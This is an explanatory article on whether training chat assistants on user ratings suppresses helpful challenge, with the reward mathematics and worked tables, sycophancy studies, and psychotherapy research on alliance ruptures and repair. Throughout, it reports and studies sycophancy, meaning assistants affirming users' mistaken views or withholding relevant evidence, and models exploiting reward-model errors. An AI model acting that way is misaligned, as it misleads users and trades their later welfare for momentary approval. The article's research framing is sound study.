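# Can assistants trained on user ratings learn to challenge people for their own good?

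## What the question asks: ratings, discomfort and later benefit

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are language models, programs that write by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Much of how they respond comes from a later stage of training, in which people (or other models standing in for people) compare possible replies and developers train the model to write more like the preferred ones. The judges usually decide within moments of reading. Quick judgments mostly work for a summary or a spreadsheet formula, because a reader can soon see whether it is any good. Advice about someone's life is harder to judge quickly, because it can be unwelcome today and look right a month later.

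A user might come back every few days to ask about a partner's messages, wanting to hear that nothing is wrong. Perhaps the partner took a day to answer, or wrote "ok" under a long affectionate note. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the comforting reply as "They're probably just busy...don't overthink it." They see nothing wrong with that reply on its own, but they worry that weeks of such replies can delay an honest look at the relationship, while no judgement of a single reply counts the delay against it. The assistant could instead gently point out that this is the fifth such question this month and that the relief seems to last about two days, and ask whether the user has talked to the partner directly.

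It isn't obvious which reply is better, because the assistant has heard only one side of the story. The partner may well be busy. The user may be an anxious person in a good relationship, in which case the assistant should question the checking rather than the partner. Or the user may have had a terrible day and need ten minutes of kindness before anything else.

### How ratings become training

After its first training, a language model only continues text. When asked a question, it may answer and then go on to produce whatever tends to follow such sentences on the internet. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the standard remedy, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022. Developers first train the model on good examples of questions with answers, so that it behaves like an assistant, and then begin preference training.

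The model writes two or more replies to the same message, which differ because it picks its words partly at random. A judge reads them side by side and marks the better one, sometimes on a scale from "slightly" to "much" better, which developers commonly reduce to a plain choice before training. Lambert stresses that the "chosen" reply only has to beat the one beside it, and both may be poor. If every reply to the worried user is some version of "they're busy", the judge can only choose between reassuring replies, and the comparison doesn't directly show whether challenging the user with a question would have been better.

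People cannot judge every reply in a long training run, so developers fit a reward model to the comparisons: a second model that reads a reply and returns a number. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, set out the usual rule for fitting it, the Bradley–Terry model, which ties a difference in scores to the chance of winning a comparison:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

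Here r(A) is the score of reply A, and equal scores mean that judges are equally likely to prefer either reply. Suppose, for illustration, that judges picked the comforting reply over the challenging one in 70 comparisons out of 100. A reward model that fits those choices would score the comforting reply about 0.85 higher. We can't tell from that difference why judges preferred it. They may have found the comforting reply wiser, better written, or just nicer to read.

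Then comes the optimization itself. The language model writes fresh replies, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (one that learns by trial and reward) makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The reward model is only an approximation, and a model that chases its scores too hard ends up exploiting its mistakes. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the setup of Shapira and colleagues, training looks for the model that maximizes

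average reward − (1/β) × drift

with drift measured by KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. A large β makes drift cheap and lets training push hard towards whatever scores well. That push is the optimization pressure.

The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A common variant, direct preference optimization (DPO), drops the separate reward model and trains directly on the pairs, raising the probability of the chosen reply and lowering that of the rejected one relative to the starting model. "Preference training" refers to both methods.

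Commercial assistants learn from more than user ratings. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company scores replies on several signals, including correctness, safety, fit with its written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like the reply. The weight given to each signal affects how the assistant behaves. For mathematics and code, developers can also reward a reply for passing an automatic check. No such check exists for whether a partner is losing interest, so scoring replies in conversations like the worried user's depends heavily on somebody's judgement.

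### Who does the judging

It matters a lot whose judgement that is, and an answer that holds for one kind of judge may fail for another.

Paid raters work through conversations under long written instructions, often for a company that sells the resulting data. The conversations usually have nothing to do with their own lives. A rater who reads the worried user's messages doesn't feel the worry, and might find the challenging reply refreshing or mark it down because the instructions ask for warmth. Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman, about whether the person who writes the prompt should also compare the replies. Splitting the two jobs might reduce sycophancy, but it makes long conversations impractical to collect, since someone has to choose a reply before the conversation can continue.

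Users who click a thumbs up or down do have something at stake, and they feel the discomfort of a question as they rate it. The timing of their judgement is important because they are also the only judges who will find out first-hand what happened with the partner. An immediate rating comes during or just after the conversation, before anyone knows the consequences, while a hindsight rating comes once the consequences, real or simulated, are known. The same user could give a thumbs down at first and be grateful months later.

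Later gratitude is still an opinion, though, and people can be grateful for advice that had no effect. Delayed welfare means how the person fares days, weeks or months later, by measures such as symptoms, regret, learning or progress on their own goals. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) coins the term "alignment myopia" for using immediate preferences as a proxy for later benefit.

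Clinicians and other experts judge by a standard of practice. For example, *Rolling With Resistance* (Chen, Shen and Tang, 2026) builds on 133 counselling transcripts labelled by experts and takes its scoring criteria from a code for assessing motivational interviewing, a counselling style that helps people change habits such as drinking. An expert can value a question that the client dislikes. But the expert is grading the reply against a theory of good counselling, and unless someone follows up with the client, only that theory supports the conclusion that the reply helped.

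Lambert estimates that one human comparison costs a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, while one from a leading AI model costs less than a cent. As a rule of thumb, Lambert considers human data noisy but not very biased, and AI data consistent but biased, so an AI judge that favors soothing replies will favor them across the whole dataset. Developers can steer such a judge with a list of written principles (a "constitution") or a checklist for the particular prompt (a "rubric"). The checklist could include an item that a good reply to the fifth worried message mentions the other four, but somebody has to know when that item belongs there.

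### Challenge, beneficial discomfort and sycophancy

A challenge is a reply in which the assistant questions the user's view or plan, or asks for effort the user would rather avoid. Such a reply counts as a challenge even if it is rude or mistaken.

Beneficial discomfort is discomfort that a reply causes and that leaves the person better off later than a more comfortable reply would have. Anderson and colleagues compare it to the experience of an athlete who feels physical discomfort in the gym and pride at a personal record. Such a benefit is hard to establish because nobody can give the worried user both replies and compare the results, and a user who did well after a challenge might have done just as well after comfort. Evidence therefore has to come from simulated users or from comparing groups of people who received different treatment. It can also depend on when the outcome is measured,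 since a break-up may look like a disaster after a week and a relief after a year.

Sycophancy is agreeing with or affirming the user when this is not warranted. Researchers disagree about when agreement is unwarranted. Shapira and colleagues count only agreement with a false belief that the user has signalled. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) also requires that the model give the right answer to a neutral version of the question, which excludes errors caused by ignorance. These definitions make sycophancy easier to measure cleanly, but they need a right answer. Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* that relationship problems and moral dilemmas have none to check against. They collect older definitions, including one from 2021 by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, who describes sycophants as doing "whatever it takes to make you short-term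 happy" regardless of the long-term consequences. Her definition fits the worried user better, because it depends on consequences and doesn't require judging the partner.

Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, offer a test for sycophancy that also works when there is no known answer. A reply is sycophantic only if the user has given a cue (a belief, a preference or a self-image), the reply moves towards that cue, and doing so makes it less honest or less careful with evidence, for example by holding back a correction or leaving out a relevant alternative. Warmth, empathy and real agreement are not sycophantic on their own. On the first evening, "they're probably just busy" is arguably not sycophantic, because it is a fair guess and is stated as one. On the tenth evening, with nine similar conversations in the assistant's memory, the same reply leaves out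 the most relevant evidence the assistant has. A judge who reads only the latest message therefore cannot apply the test properly.

The assistant can be kind even on the tenth evening. Anderson and colleagues distinguish supporting a person from endorsing their reading of events, and saying "that sounds like a miserable night" offers support without endorsing that reading.

### Disagreement, effort and damage to the relationship

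Disagreeing with someone, asking effort of them and hurting the relationship are different things, though people often talk about "pushback" as if they were one. The worried user fears that their partner is pulling away, so the comforting reply disagrees with them, even though it goes along with their wish to hear that all is well. A researcher who measured challenge by counting disagreements would wrongly count that reply as a challenge.

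An assistant can ask a user for effort without disagreeing with them. It can accept that the silence is worrying and still suggest that the user talk to the partner, or wait two days before asking again. Whether the assistant disagrees or asks for effort, how it does so can harm its relationship with the user or leave it intact.

Chen and colleagues make this separation by giving a counsellor's reply two scores. Goal persistence is whether the reply stays focused on the change the client came to consider. Relational attunement is whether it responds to the client's stated position and respects their right to decide, which the paper describes as "attunement, not agreement". A counsellor who drops the goal to keep things pleasant has capitulated, while one who pursues it by arguing, warning or giving orders is confronting the client. Good practice scores high on both measures.

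Psychotherapy researchers have a vocabulary for the relationship itself. Following the psychologist Edward Bordin, Zilcha-Mano and Muran (2024), in *Thinking Transtheoretically About Alliance and Rupture*, define the alliance as agreement between therapist and patient on goals and tasks, together with a bond of trust and respect. A rupture is a breakdown in that collaboration or a strain in the bond; it shows as withdrawal (shutting down, avoiding the subject) or as confrontation (complaining, trying to control the other person). Repair is whatever restores the collaboration and the bond. The therapist might acknowledge the problem, explain the reason for a task or change it, and, as *Responding to Key Process Markers as a Focus of Psychotherapy Training* adds, accept part of the responsibility. (In this vocabulary confrontation is a sign of rupture and often comes from the patient, whereas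 in motivational interviewing it is the counsellor's mistake.)

Disagreement can put a bond at risk. *Discursive angles on the relationship in psychotherapy* explains that a person who meets opposition may stop feeling supported, liked or appreciated. But a challenge need not cause a rupture. If the worried user has said that they want to check less, and has asked the assistant to point out when they are checking again, then doing so carries out an agreed task. The user may be uncomfortable and still feel that they and the assistant are on the same side.

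A rupture can also happen without a challenge. *Emotion Talk in Psychotherapy*, a review of detailed studies of therapy talk, describes Finnish sessions in which therapists rejected clients' bids for empathy, which could raise tension to the point of rupture. An assistant could do much the same by giving a brisk list of tips to a user who wants empathy. Constant comfort can also weaken trust once the user notices that the answer never changes.

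Ratings can miss users who withdraw. A user who confronts the assistant will probably click thumbs down, but one who withdraws may type "ok thanks" and close the window without rating anything, so the developer's records will show a polite ending.

### Three questions to answer separately

Whether training on ratings makes a model challenge people less often depends on whose ratings are used, how often the model challenged people beforehand, and what other training signals are used. For example, a strong reward for accuracy could preserve some kinds of challenge, such as correcting a wrong date, but not the kind that would help the worried user.

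Being challenged probably helps some people later, but only if it comes at the right moment, so the average effect over everyone is of little use in deciding whether an assistant should challenge a particular person at a particular time. If challenge mostly doesn't help, little would be lost if assistants did it less, and people might even be better off.

Can developers build a reward that distinguishes helpful challenges from unhelpful ones? Rewarding every challenge would be easy, but the assistant would then learn to question the user on the terrible day as readily as on the tenth identical evening. A developer who measured only how often it challenged people would count both as successes.

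## Mathematical analysis: when training on ratings makes challenge rarer

If raters slightly prefer comforting replies to challenging ones, how much rarer will challenge be after training? Shapira and colleagues answer a similar question about sycophancy. They assume that the reward model learns from unlimited comparisons and that optimization reaches the exact best solution. Real training meets neither assumption, but the ideal case is simple enough to work through by hand.

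### How optimization magnifies a reward gap

The training objective described earlier, average reward minus (1/β) × drift, has an exact solution. For a given prompt, the trained model writes a reply y with probability

new probability of y = starting probability of y × e^(β·r(y)) / Z

where r(y) is the reward and Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. If two replies differ in reward by d, training multiplies the odds between them by e^(βd), so a larger β means stronger optimization. In Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, the same solution appears for DPO.

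To follow a kind of behaviour rather than a single reply, let g(y) be 1 if the reply shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. The central theorem of Shapira and colleagues is then

share showing the behaviour after training − share before = Cov(g, e^(βr)) / Z

with the covariance taken over the replies that the starting model would write. It is positive when replies that show the behaviour tend to have higher values of e^(βr). For a yes-or-no behaviour the right-hand side becomes

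p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / Z

where p is the starting share, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) among replies with and without the behaviour. When the behaviour is sycophancy, here agreement with the user's false belief, it rises on that prompt exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

The change also depends on the factor p(1 − p). This is close to zero for a model that gives the right answer whatever the user hints, so training on ratings makes challenge only slightly rarer in such a model. It is also close to zero for a model that never challenges anyone, and no reward for challenge, however large, can increase a share that starts at zero.

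Under weak optimization (a small β), the change is roughly β × p(1 − p) × the difference in average reward between the two kinds of reply. Its direction therefore depends only on which kind has the higher average, which is the paper's "mean-gap" condition. As β grows, the highest-scoring replies dominate m₁ and m₀, and a few of them can reverse the direction. In the paper's counterexample, one kind of reply always earns a reward of 1, while the other usually earns 0 but very occasionally earns a lot. The steady kind becomes more common at first, then rarer once optimization is strong enough.

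Developers can also use a reward model without any further training, by drawing N replies and keeping the one with the highest score. For this "best-of-N" method the change is

N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where U is the share of the model's replies that score no higher than the one in question. Only the ranking enters this formula, so a tiny gap can do as much as a large one. Suppose a model challenges 30% of the time and every comforting reply outscores every challenging one by a hair. With N = 4, a challenge survives only if all four drafts are challenges, which happens less than 1% of the time. Rewards for the two kinds of reply normally overlap, and the effect is then milder.

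### How raters' choices create the gap

In this analysis, a reward gap in favor of agreement comes from the raters, and optimization amplifies it. The gap can arise only from "mixed pairs", which are comparisons between a reply that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. Shapira and colleagues average, over all mixed pairs, the log-odds that a rater prefers the agreeing reply. If the Bradley–Terry model can describe the raters' choices exactly, this average equals the difference in mean reward between the two kinds of reply. If it can't, a positive average still guarantees a reward gap in favor of agreement, as long as the average is large compared with the model's errors on mixed pairs.

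The average log-odds of comfort beating challenge can be negative even when comfort wins most comparisons. If nine out of ten comforting replies beat the challenging ones 60 to 40 and the tenth loses 1 to 99, comfort wins 54% of all comparisons. The average log-odds are still slightly negative (about −0.09), so weak optimization would make challenge a little more common. Predicting the effect of training therefore requires knowing how lopsided the individual comparisons are.

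*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* found, in existing preference data, that raters more often prefer a reply that matches the user's views. Shapira and colleagues offer two explanations for this preference. A rater may pick the more supportive reply without sharing the user's belief, or may share the user's mistake and pick the reply that confirms it. They conjecture, but don't test, that if shared mistakes matter much, the preference should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies. The user who is worried about a partner's messages would be rating replies to their own prompt, and would also be relieved by a comforting answer.

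### The experiments on factual questions

To see how often actual reward models favor agreement, Shapira and colleagues took questions from public quiz sets such as TriviaQA and TruthfulQA and added pressure from a user. In some prompts the user hesitantly suggests an answer, such as that muscle turns into fat without exercise. In others the user doubts the assistant's first answer and asks whether it is sure. The researchers generated 128 replies to each prompt, telling the model to back the user in half of them and to put accuracy first in the other half. They then scored the replies with three public reward models that had been trained on human comparisons and ranged from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters.

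Agreement had a higher average score than correction on roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, and slightly more often when the user questioned the assistant's answer. The larger reward models did no better than the small one. Correction scored higher on most prompts, which suggests that ratings don't always reward flattery.

The researchers next checked whether the gap predicts behavior. They applied best-of-N to another model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that had not yet had preference training. Choosing from more candidates made the selected reply endorse the user's error more often where the reward favored agreement, and less often where it favored correction. A version of this model trained with reinforcement learning was also more sycophantic than the version before that training.

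The direction of the effect seems reliable for factual questions. The 30 to 40% figure is less certain because the agreeing and correcting replies came from different instructions and may also differ in tone and length, which the researchers did not control for. Some of the measured gap may reflect a preference for encouraging prose rather than for agreement.

### From false beliefs to unwelcome challenges

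Shapira and colleagues' result is about assistants agreeing with a false belief. Their proof doesn't cover assistants that avoid helpful challenges, so applying the result to them is an inference, and some parts of that inference are safer than others.

The covariance theorem holds for any behaviour that someone can score, so g can also be defined as 1 for a reply that challenges the user. This requires a workable way to sort replies into challenging and comforting ones, and a starting model that writes some of both.

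The raters' preference doesn't necessarily carry over from factual questions to the worried user's question. Raters can look up the answer to a factual question and reward a correction for being right. They can't check the answer to the worried user's question that way, so they may have less reason to mark down a comforting reply. But "they're probably just busy" contradicts what the user fears, so raters who simply prefer agreement might mark it down. Researchers need to measure the preference for comfort over challenge directly, in the kind of conversation in question.

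The formula predicts how often a model will challenge people. It includes nothing about what happens to them later, so it can't show whether the challenges help.

### A worked example

Suppose that on some type of prompt, the starting model challenges the user in 30% of its replies and comforts them in the other 70%. Suppose also that raters prefer a comforting reply to a challenging one 65% of the time, and that all replies of the same kind get the same reward. The reward gap between the two kinds is then ln(65/35), or about 0.62.

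The odds of a challenge start at 30 to 70, or 0.43. At β = 1, training multiplies them by e^(−0.62), about 0.54, which leaves odds of 0.23 and a challenge in about 19% of replies. At β = 3, it multiplies them by 0.54 cubed, and challenge drops to about 6%. Raters who saw both replies chose the challenge 35% of the time, far more often than the trained model offers it.

A 65 to 35 split is more lopsided than the splits in three public preference datasets. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) graded how strongly replies in these datasets validate the user. In HH-RLHF, crowdworkers chose the more helpful reply as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena collects votes from people using an open website, and Community Alignment uses annotators in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three. Excluding ties, the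 more validating reply won about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and 52% in Community Alignment, as calculated from the paper's counts.

So 65 to 35 is steep for an average prompt. It is less far-fetched for conversations like the worried user's. When Chatbot Arena users made mistaken claims about moral or personal matters, the preferred reply was more validating than its rival 23.4 percentage points more often than it was less validating. That means a split of at least 62 to 38 without ties. (Validation is only a rough stand-in for comfort, for the reason just given.)

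The table applies these splits to the same starting model, along with an even split and one in which raters favor challenge.

| Raters' preference, comfort to challenge | Reward gap in favor of comfort | Challenge at β = 1 | Challenge at β = 3 | Challenge at β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 to 35 | 0.62 | 19% | 6% | 0.1% |
| 59 to 41 | 0.36 | 23% | 13% | 1% |
| 52 to 48 | 0.08 | 28% | 25% | 16% |
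| 50 to 50 | 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 45 to 55 | −0.20 | 34% | 44% | 76% |

According to Slocum and colleagues, developers typically weight the drift penalty at 0.01 to 0.1, which corresponds to a β of 10 to 100 here, so the last column (β = 10) is within the usual range. They calculate that at β = 10, a model that started out equally likely to write either of two replies ends up writing the popular one 99.9999% of the time, even if the preference for it is only 80 to 20. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) calls the extreme case "preference collapse" and shows that it can occur even with a perfect reward model.

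Deployed assistants do still disagree with people, so the last column shouldn't be read as a forecast. Training rarely reaches the exact optimum, and Xiao and colleagues note that OpenAI appears to stop it early, which limits the effect without removing it. Still, small preferences are a reason to worry, because a 52 to 48 preference is hard to notice in a dataset and would cut challenge by nearly half at β = 10.

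### Blunt and skilled challenge

Raters judge particular replies, and some challenging replies are much better than others. Suppose the 30% consists of blunt challenges (25% of all replies), which raters prefer to comfort 25% of the time, and skilled ones (5% of all replies), which they prefer to comfort 55% of the time. A blunt reply might tell the worried user to stop being so needy, while a skilled one might sympathize first and then mention that this is the fifth such question this month.

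| Kind of reply | Before training | β = 1 | β = 3 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort | 70% | 83% | 87% | 65% |
| Blunt challenge | 25% | 10% | 1% | under 0.1% |
| Skilled challenge | 5% | 7% | 11% | 35% |
| All challenge | 30% | 17% | 13% | 35% |

At β = 3 the total has fallen to about 13%, but skilled challenge has more than doubled. A developer who only counted challenges would report that training had made the assistant more timid. Past a β of about 9, the total rises above its starting level, because skilled replies have the highest reward, which eventually makes up for how rare they were at the start. This is the same reversal as in Shapira and colleagues' counterexample. The average challenge scores well below the average comforting reply throughout.

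The outcome depends heavily on whether the reward model can distinguish skilled challenges from blunt ones. If it gave every challenge the same score, that score would reflect their average record against comforting replies, which is 30 wins in 100. At β = 3, all challenges together would then fall to about 3% of replies, and skilled challenges would shrink from 5% to about 0.5% instead of growing to 11%. Reward models do make errors of this general kind. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof that a simple reward model, which adds up fixed features of a reply, can rank two replies in the wrong order even when every rater agrees on the right one. The model has only a few adjustable weights to fit all the comparisons, so the common comparisons can outweigh the others. If most challenges in the data are blunt, the model might score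 a rare skilled one too low because it resembles them.

Starting with more skilled challenges would help as well. At β = 3, a model that began with 10% skilled and 20% blunt would end up with about 21% skilled. Developers could get there by writing better examples for the earlier training stage, without changing any rater's mind. (It remains an open question whether the challenges that raters consider skilled are the ones that help people later.)

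### A penalty on agreement

Shapira and colleagues also work out how to keep optimization from increasing sycophancy while changing as little else as possible. On prompts that contain a false belief, they subtract a penalty λ from the reward of every reply that agrees with it. The right size for a given prompt is

λ = (1/β) × ln(m₁ / m₀), or zero if that is negative

where m₁ and m₀ are again the averages of e^(βr) for agreeing and correcting replies. They prove that of all the models that agree no more often than the starting model did, this penalty produces the one closest to what ordinary training would have given.

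In the worked example, the penalty on comfort is 0.62, which cancels the reward gap and keeps challenge at 30%. In the version with blunt and skilled replies, at β = 3, a penalty of about 0.36 on comfort also keeps challenge at 30% of all replies, with skilled challenge making up 27% and blunt challenge only 3%. The penalty restores the amount of challenge, while the rewards still favor skilled challenge over blunt, as the raters do.

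Shapira and colleagues' analysis of their penalty is theoretical, and they don't train a model with it. They cite Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy under best-of-N by subtracting a measure of agreement from the reward. Using a separate λ for every prompt would be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues derive a version with a single value for all prompts that contain a false belief. Either version needs a detector that recognizes agreement, including agreement that shows only in what a reply leaves out. A strongly optimized model would tend to exploit the detector's mistakes.

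The guarantee also only keeps the trained model from agreeing more than the starting model did, so if the starting model was already too soothing, the trained one can be too.

Shapira and colleagues penalize agreement only where the user is wrong, which can be checked against the answer to a quiz question. A penalty meant to encourage challenge would also have to identify when comfort is a mistake, because penalizing comfort everywhere would be as indiscriminate as rewarding every challenge. A list of prompts where comfort is a mistake would solve this, but making one requires some idea of how people fare afterwards. This is one reason to consider rewards that include later results.

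### What is structural about the effect

Once comfort outscores challenge across the board, stronger optimization makes challenge rarer, even if nobody intends it and the reward model reflects the raters perfectly. The loss of challenge is a structural feature of preference training only in this limited sense, because the gap in scores comes from the judges and the replies they compare. When challenge scores higher, the same method works just as well to make it more common, as the last row of the first table shows.

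Judges do sometimes prefer less validating replies. In Community Alignment, annotators tended to prefer them by 7.7 percentage points when users made unsupported claims about themselves, and by 2.3 points when users made mistaken claims about moral and personal matters. For the same category of mistaken claims, Chatbot Arena users leaned 23.4 points towards validation. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that Chatbot Arena voters may just pick the reply they like, while the design of Community Alignment may lead annotators to think more about values. The contrast also fits the conjecture that people judge replies to their own prompts more leniently, but the datasets differ in too many ways to settle that. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined the labels without training models on them, so any estimate of how much these preferences would affect a model's behaviour is a prediction from the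 formula.

The researchers did run a training experiment with AI judges. They had a language model write two grading rubrics for each of 20 values, one emphasizing the value and one favoring its opposite. The values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, were chosen because a judge applying them was likely to favor sycophancy. They then trained a small Llama model against each rubric for 1,000 steps. The model wrongly went along with users in 39.9% of test cases under the emphasizing rubrics, compared with 36.9% under the opposing rubrics and 37.9% under a neutral judge. The gap between the emphasizing and opposing rubrics grew from 0.3 points after 10 steps to 3 points at the end, as one would expect if optimization were amplifying it.

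The three-point effect is small, and the researchers had picked the values to produce it. Of 20 randomly chosen values, some raised sycophancy and others lowered it. Among the selected values, mentorship was the only one that didn't raise sycophancy above the neutral level when the rubric emphasized it. One result out of 20 could be chance, but it may also be because people expect a mentor to push them a little.

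### Raters who want different things

The worked example treats the raters as one average person. A split of 65 to 35 could come from a hundred people who all lean mildly towards comfort, or from 30 people who choose the challenge nine times out of ten and 70 who choose it about one time in nine. The reward model learns nearly the same gap from both groups. At β = 3, everybody then receives a challenge about 6% of the time, including the 30 who would choose it nine times out of ten.

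Halpern and colleagues explain that one comparison per rater can't distinguish a population with a single shared taste from a divided one, but two comparisons per rater can, under fairly mild assumptions. In this example, if every rater judged two similar pairs, about 12% of the uniform population would choose the challenge both times, compared with about 25% of the divided one. Many developers instead take a majority vote among the raters of each pair and treat the dissenting votes as noise. With enough raters per pair, this makes a 65 to 35 split nearly unanimous before optimization begins.

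*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that standard preference learning combines raters' differing preferences by the Borda count, a voting rule that ranks an option by how often it beats a randomly drawn alternative. Halpern and colleagues note that this rule favors replies that nearly everyone finds acceptable over replies that some people love and others hate. A question about why the user keeps checking probably divides people more than bland sympathy, which rarely offends anyone.

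Researchers have proposed several ways to protect minority tastes. Slocum et al. and Xiao et al. both change the drift penalty so that a model's replies come closer to the proportions in which raters prefer them. That would avoid the collapse to 6%, but the model would still challenge users at random, whether or not they wanted it. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) describes a method that sorts raters into groups by their choices and trains the model to serve the worst-off group better. In its experiments, models trained on a single reward served the minority relatively poorly, while this method kept a high win rate.

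With a separate reward for each group, responses would follow each group's tastes even more closely, and would exaggerate them. At β = 3, the 30 people who like challenge would get it more than 99% of the time, and the other 70 would get it less than 0.1% of the time.

Comparisons also leave out how much each person stands to gain or lose. The 70 may find comfort slightly more pleasant, while a few of the 30 may lose months to a problem that nobody mentions. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) proves that when users differ, comparisons don't contain enough information to perfectly maximize average benefit, even if the Bradley–Terry model describes their choices correctly. In that proof, "benefit" means whatever the raters' choices reflect when they make them, so a person who hates being challenged but would be better off for it counts among the 70.

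## Psychotherapy research: ruptures, repair and how patients fare

Researchers have to follow people over time to find out who benefits from an unwelcome challenge. Psychotherapy researchers have done that for decades, and their studies of ruptures and repair look at first like evidence that discomfort can help. Patients whose relationship with the therapist breaks down and recovers tend to do better than those whose relationship stays broken. Drug and Alcohol Findings' *Resolving therapist-client tensions may promote recovery* (2018), a summary of this research, raises the "intriguing possibility" that a repaired rupture does patients more good than no rupture.

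If that were true, an assistant might help people by occasionally upsetting them and then repairing the relationship. The evidence for it is weak, partly because a rupture is a poor measure of challenge. Challenging a patient can lead to a rupture, as *From Alliance to Nexus* (2026) explains, but either can happen without the other. Rupture studies therefore track how patients fare when the relationship is strained, whatever the cause.

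### How researchers find a rupture

The simplest way to detect ruptures is to ask patients and therapists about them. In *Session-to-Session Effects of Alliance Ruptures in Outpatient CBT* (2018), Rubel, Zilcha-Mano and colleagues asked 1,210 patients and their 147 therapists about any tension, misunderstanding, conflict or disagreement between them after each session of cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which works on unhelpful thoughts and habits. They answered on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("constantly"), and any answer above 1 counted as a rupture. Patients reported ruptures in 8.5% of nearly 39,000 sessions, and therapists in 34.4%. The researchers suspect that patients hesitate to report tension and that therapists worry too much about it.

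Other researchers train observers to code recordings. The Rupture Resolution Rating System, or 3RS, lists seven signs of withdrawal (such as minimal answers), seven of confrontation (such as complaints about the therapist) and ten ways of resolving a rupture. *Alliance Ruptures and Resolutions in Personality Disorders* (Schenk, Fürer and colleagues, 2020) describes a study of ten adolescents with borderline personality disorder, in which coders found at least one rupture in 72% of sessions. Coders can catch a rupture that neither person mentions, but coding is slow and expensive, so samples are small. Coders may also see a rupture where the patient felt none. *Repairing Alliance Ruptures* (Safran, Muran and Eubanks-Carter, 2011) reports that, across 151 sessions, observers using an older coding system found ruptures in 77% and patients in 42%, with no significant association between the two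 sets of judgements.

A third approach infers ruptures from drops in patients' regular ratings of the alliance. One team counted a fall of at least one point on a standard questionnaire as a rupture, and a return to within 0.25 points of the old score in three to five sessions as a repair. This method suits large samples, but according to *Alliance Ruptures and Psychotherapy Outcomes* (Babl, Gómez Penedo and colleagues, 2026), it can miss withdrawal and ruptures that patient and therapist repair within a session. It can also mistake chance for repair, because a score that happens to fall one week will usually rise again.

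Of these methods, the patient's questionnaire is the most similar to a user's rating of a chatbot. Patients consistently report fewer ruptures than therapists or observers do, so a developer who relied on users' complaints would probably miss many ruptures too.

### What a repair looks like

Safran and colleagues describe the case of Liz, a 26-year-old with a history of depression and of relationships with domineering men. She seemed cooperative, but her therapist noticed that he kept asking concrete questions to keep the conversation running smoothly, and began to doubt that she was emotionally engaged. He told her so, and added that his questions might be keeping her from what mattered most to her. When Liz asked what he thought, he observed that each was asking the other to take the lead, and she replied, "You're the doctor."

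He asked what his being the doctor meant to her. It turned out she felt far less powerful than he was and wanted to know exactly what he expected, so that she wouldn't disappoint him. In the next session she brought up, unprompted, her history of submitting to men and resenting it afterwards. The alliance grew stronger, and they could then examine the pattern in her relationships and in the therapy.

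Liz and her therapist never quarreled, and a reader of the transcript might have seen only a polite patient answering questions. The therapist's remark was a mild challenge, but he began by acknowledging his own part in the problem.

Most repairs don't need to go this deep, and sometimes the therapist just changes the task. In one of Safran and colleagues' examples, a therapist challenges a patient's way of thinking, which causes a rupture, and then repairs it by validating the patient's experience. Some repaired ruptures are therefore cases where the therapist dropped the challenge, which makes them questionable evidence for challenging people more.

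In Eubanks, Burckell and Goldfried (2018), raters generally considered attempts to change a patient's patterns less effective during a rupture but effective in later sessions. An attempted repair can also make a rupture worse. *Emotion Talk in Psychotherapy* describes therapists who answered a complaint with "yeah of course of course" followed by "but", appearing to give way while still defending their own view.

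### The pooled results

The broadest finding is that patients who have a good alliance with their therapist tend to have better results. *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy* (Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues, 2018) pooled 295 studies and found that only 2% of the correlations were negative. *The role of interpersonal coordination dynamics in alliance rupture and repair processes* (Høgenhaug, Kongerslev and Kjaersdam Telléus, 2024) gives the average correlation as r = 0.28. (r runs from −1 to 1, and psychologists commonly call 0.1 small, 0.3 medium and 0.5 large.) This correlation alone isn't evidence that discomfort helps patients, since a therapist might also build a strong alliance by being pleasant.

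Safran and colleagues pooled three studies of rupture repair. Eubanks, Muran and Safran (2019) updated that analysis, and Babl and colleagues later pooled correlations between ruptures and outcome.

| What researchers related to better outcomes | Source | Evidence | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stronger alliance | Flückiger and colleagues | 295 studies, over 30,000 patients | 0.28 |
| Rupture-repair episodes | Safran and colleagues | 3 studies, 148 patients | 0.24 |
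| Repaired rather than unrepaired ruptures | Eubanks, Muran and Safran | 11 studies, 1,314 patients | 0.29 |
| More, or more intense, ruptures | Babl and colleagues | 4 studies, 301 clients | −0.21 |
| Training therapists in repair | Eubanks, Muran and Safran | 6 studies, 276 trainees | 0.11 (not significant) |

Patients with more ruptures did somewhat worse, and among those who had ruptures, patients with repairs did better. Both relationships are modest. The correlation of 0.29 between repair and outcome means that repair statistically accounts for about 8% of the variation in outcomes.

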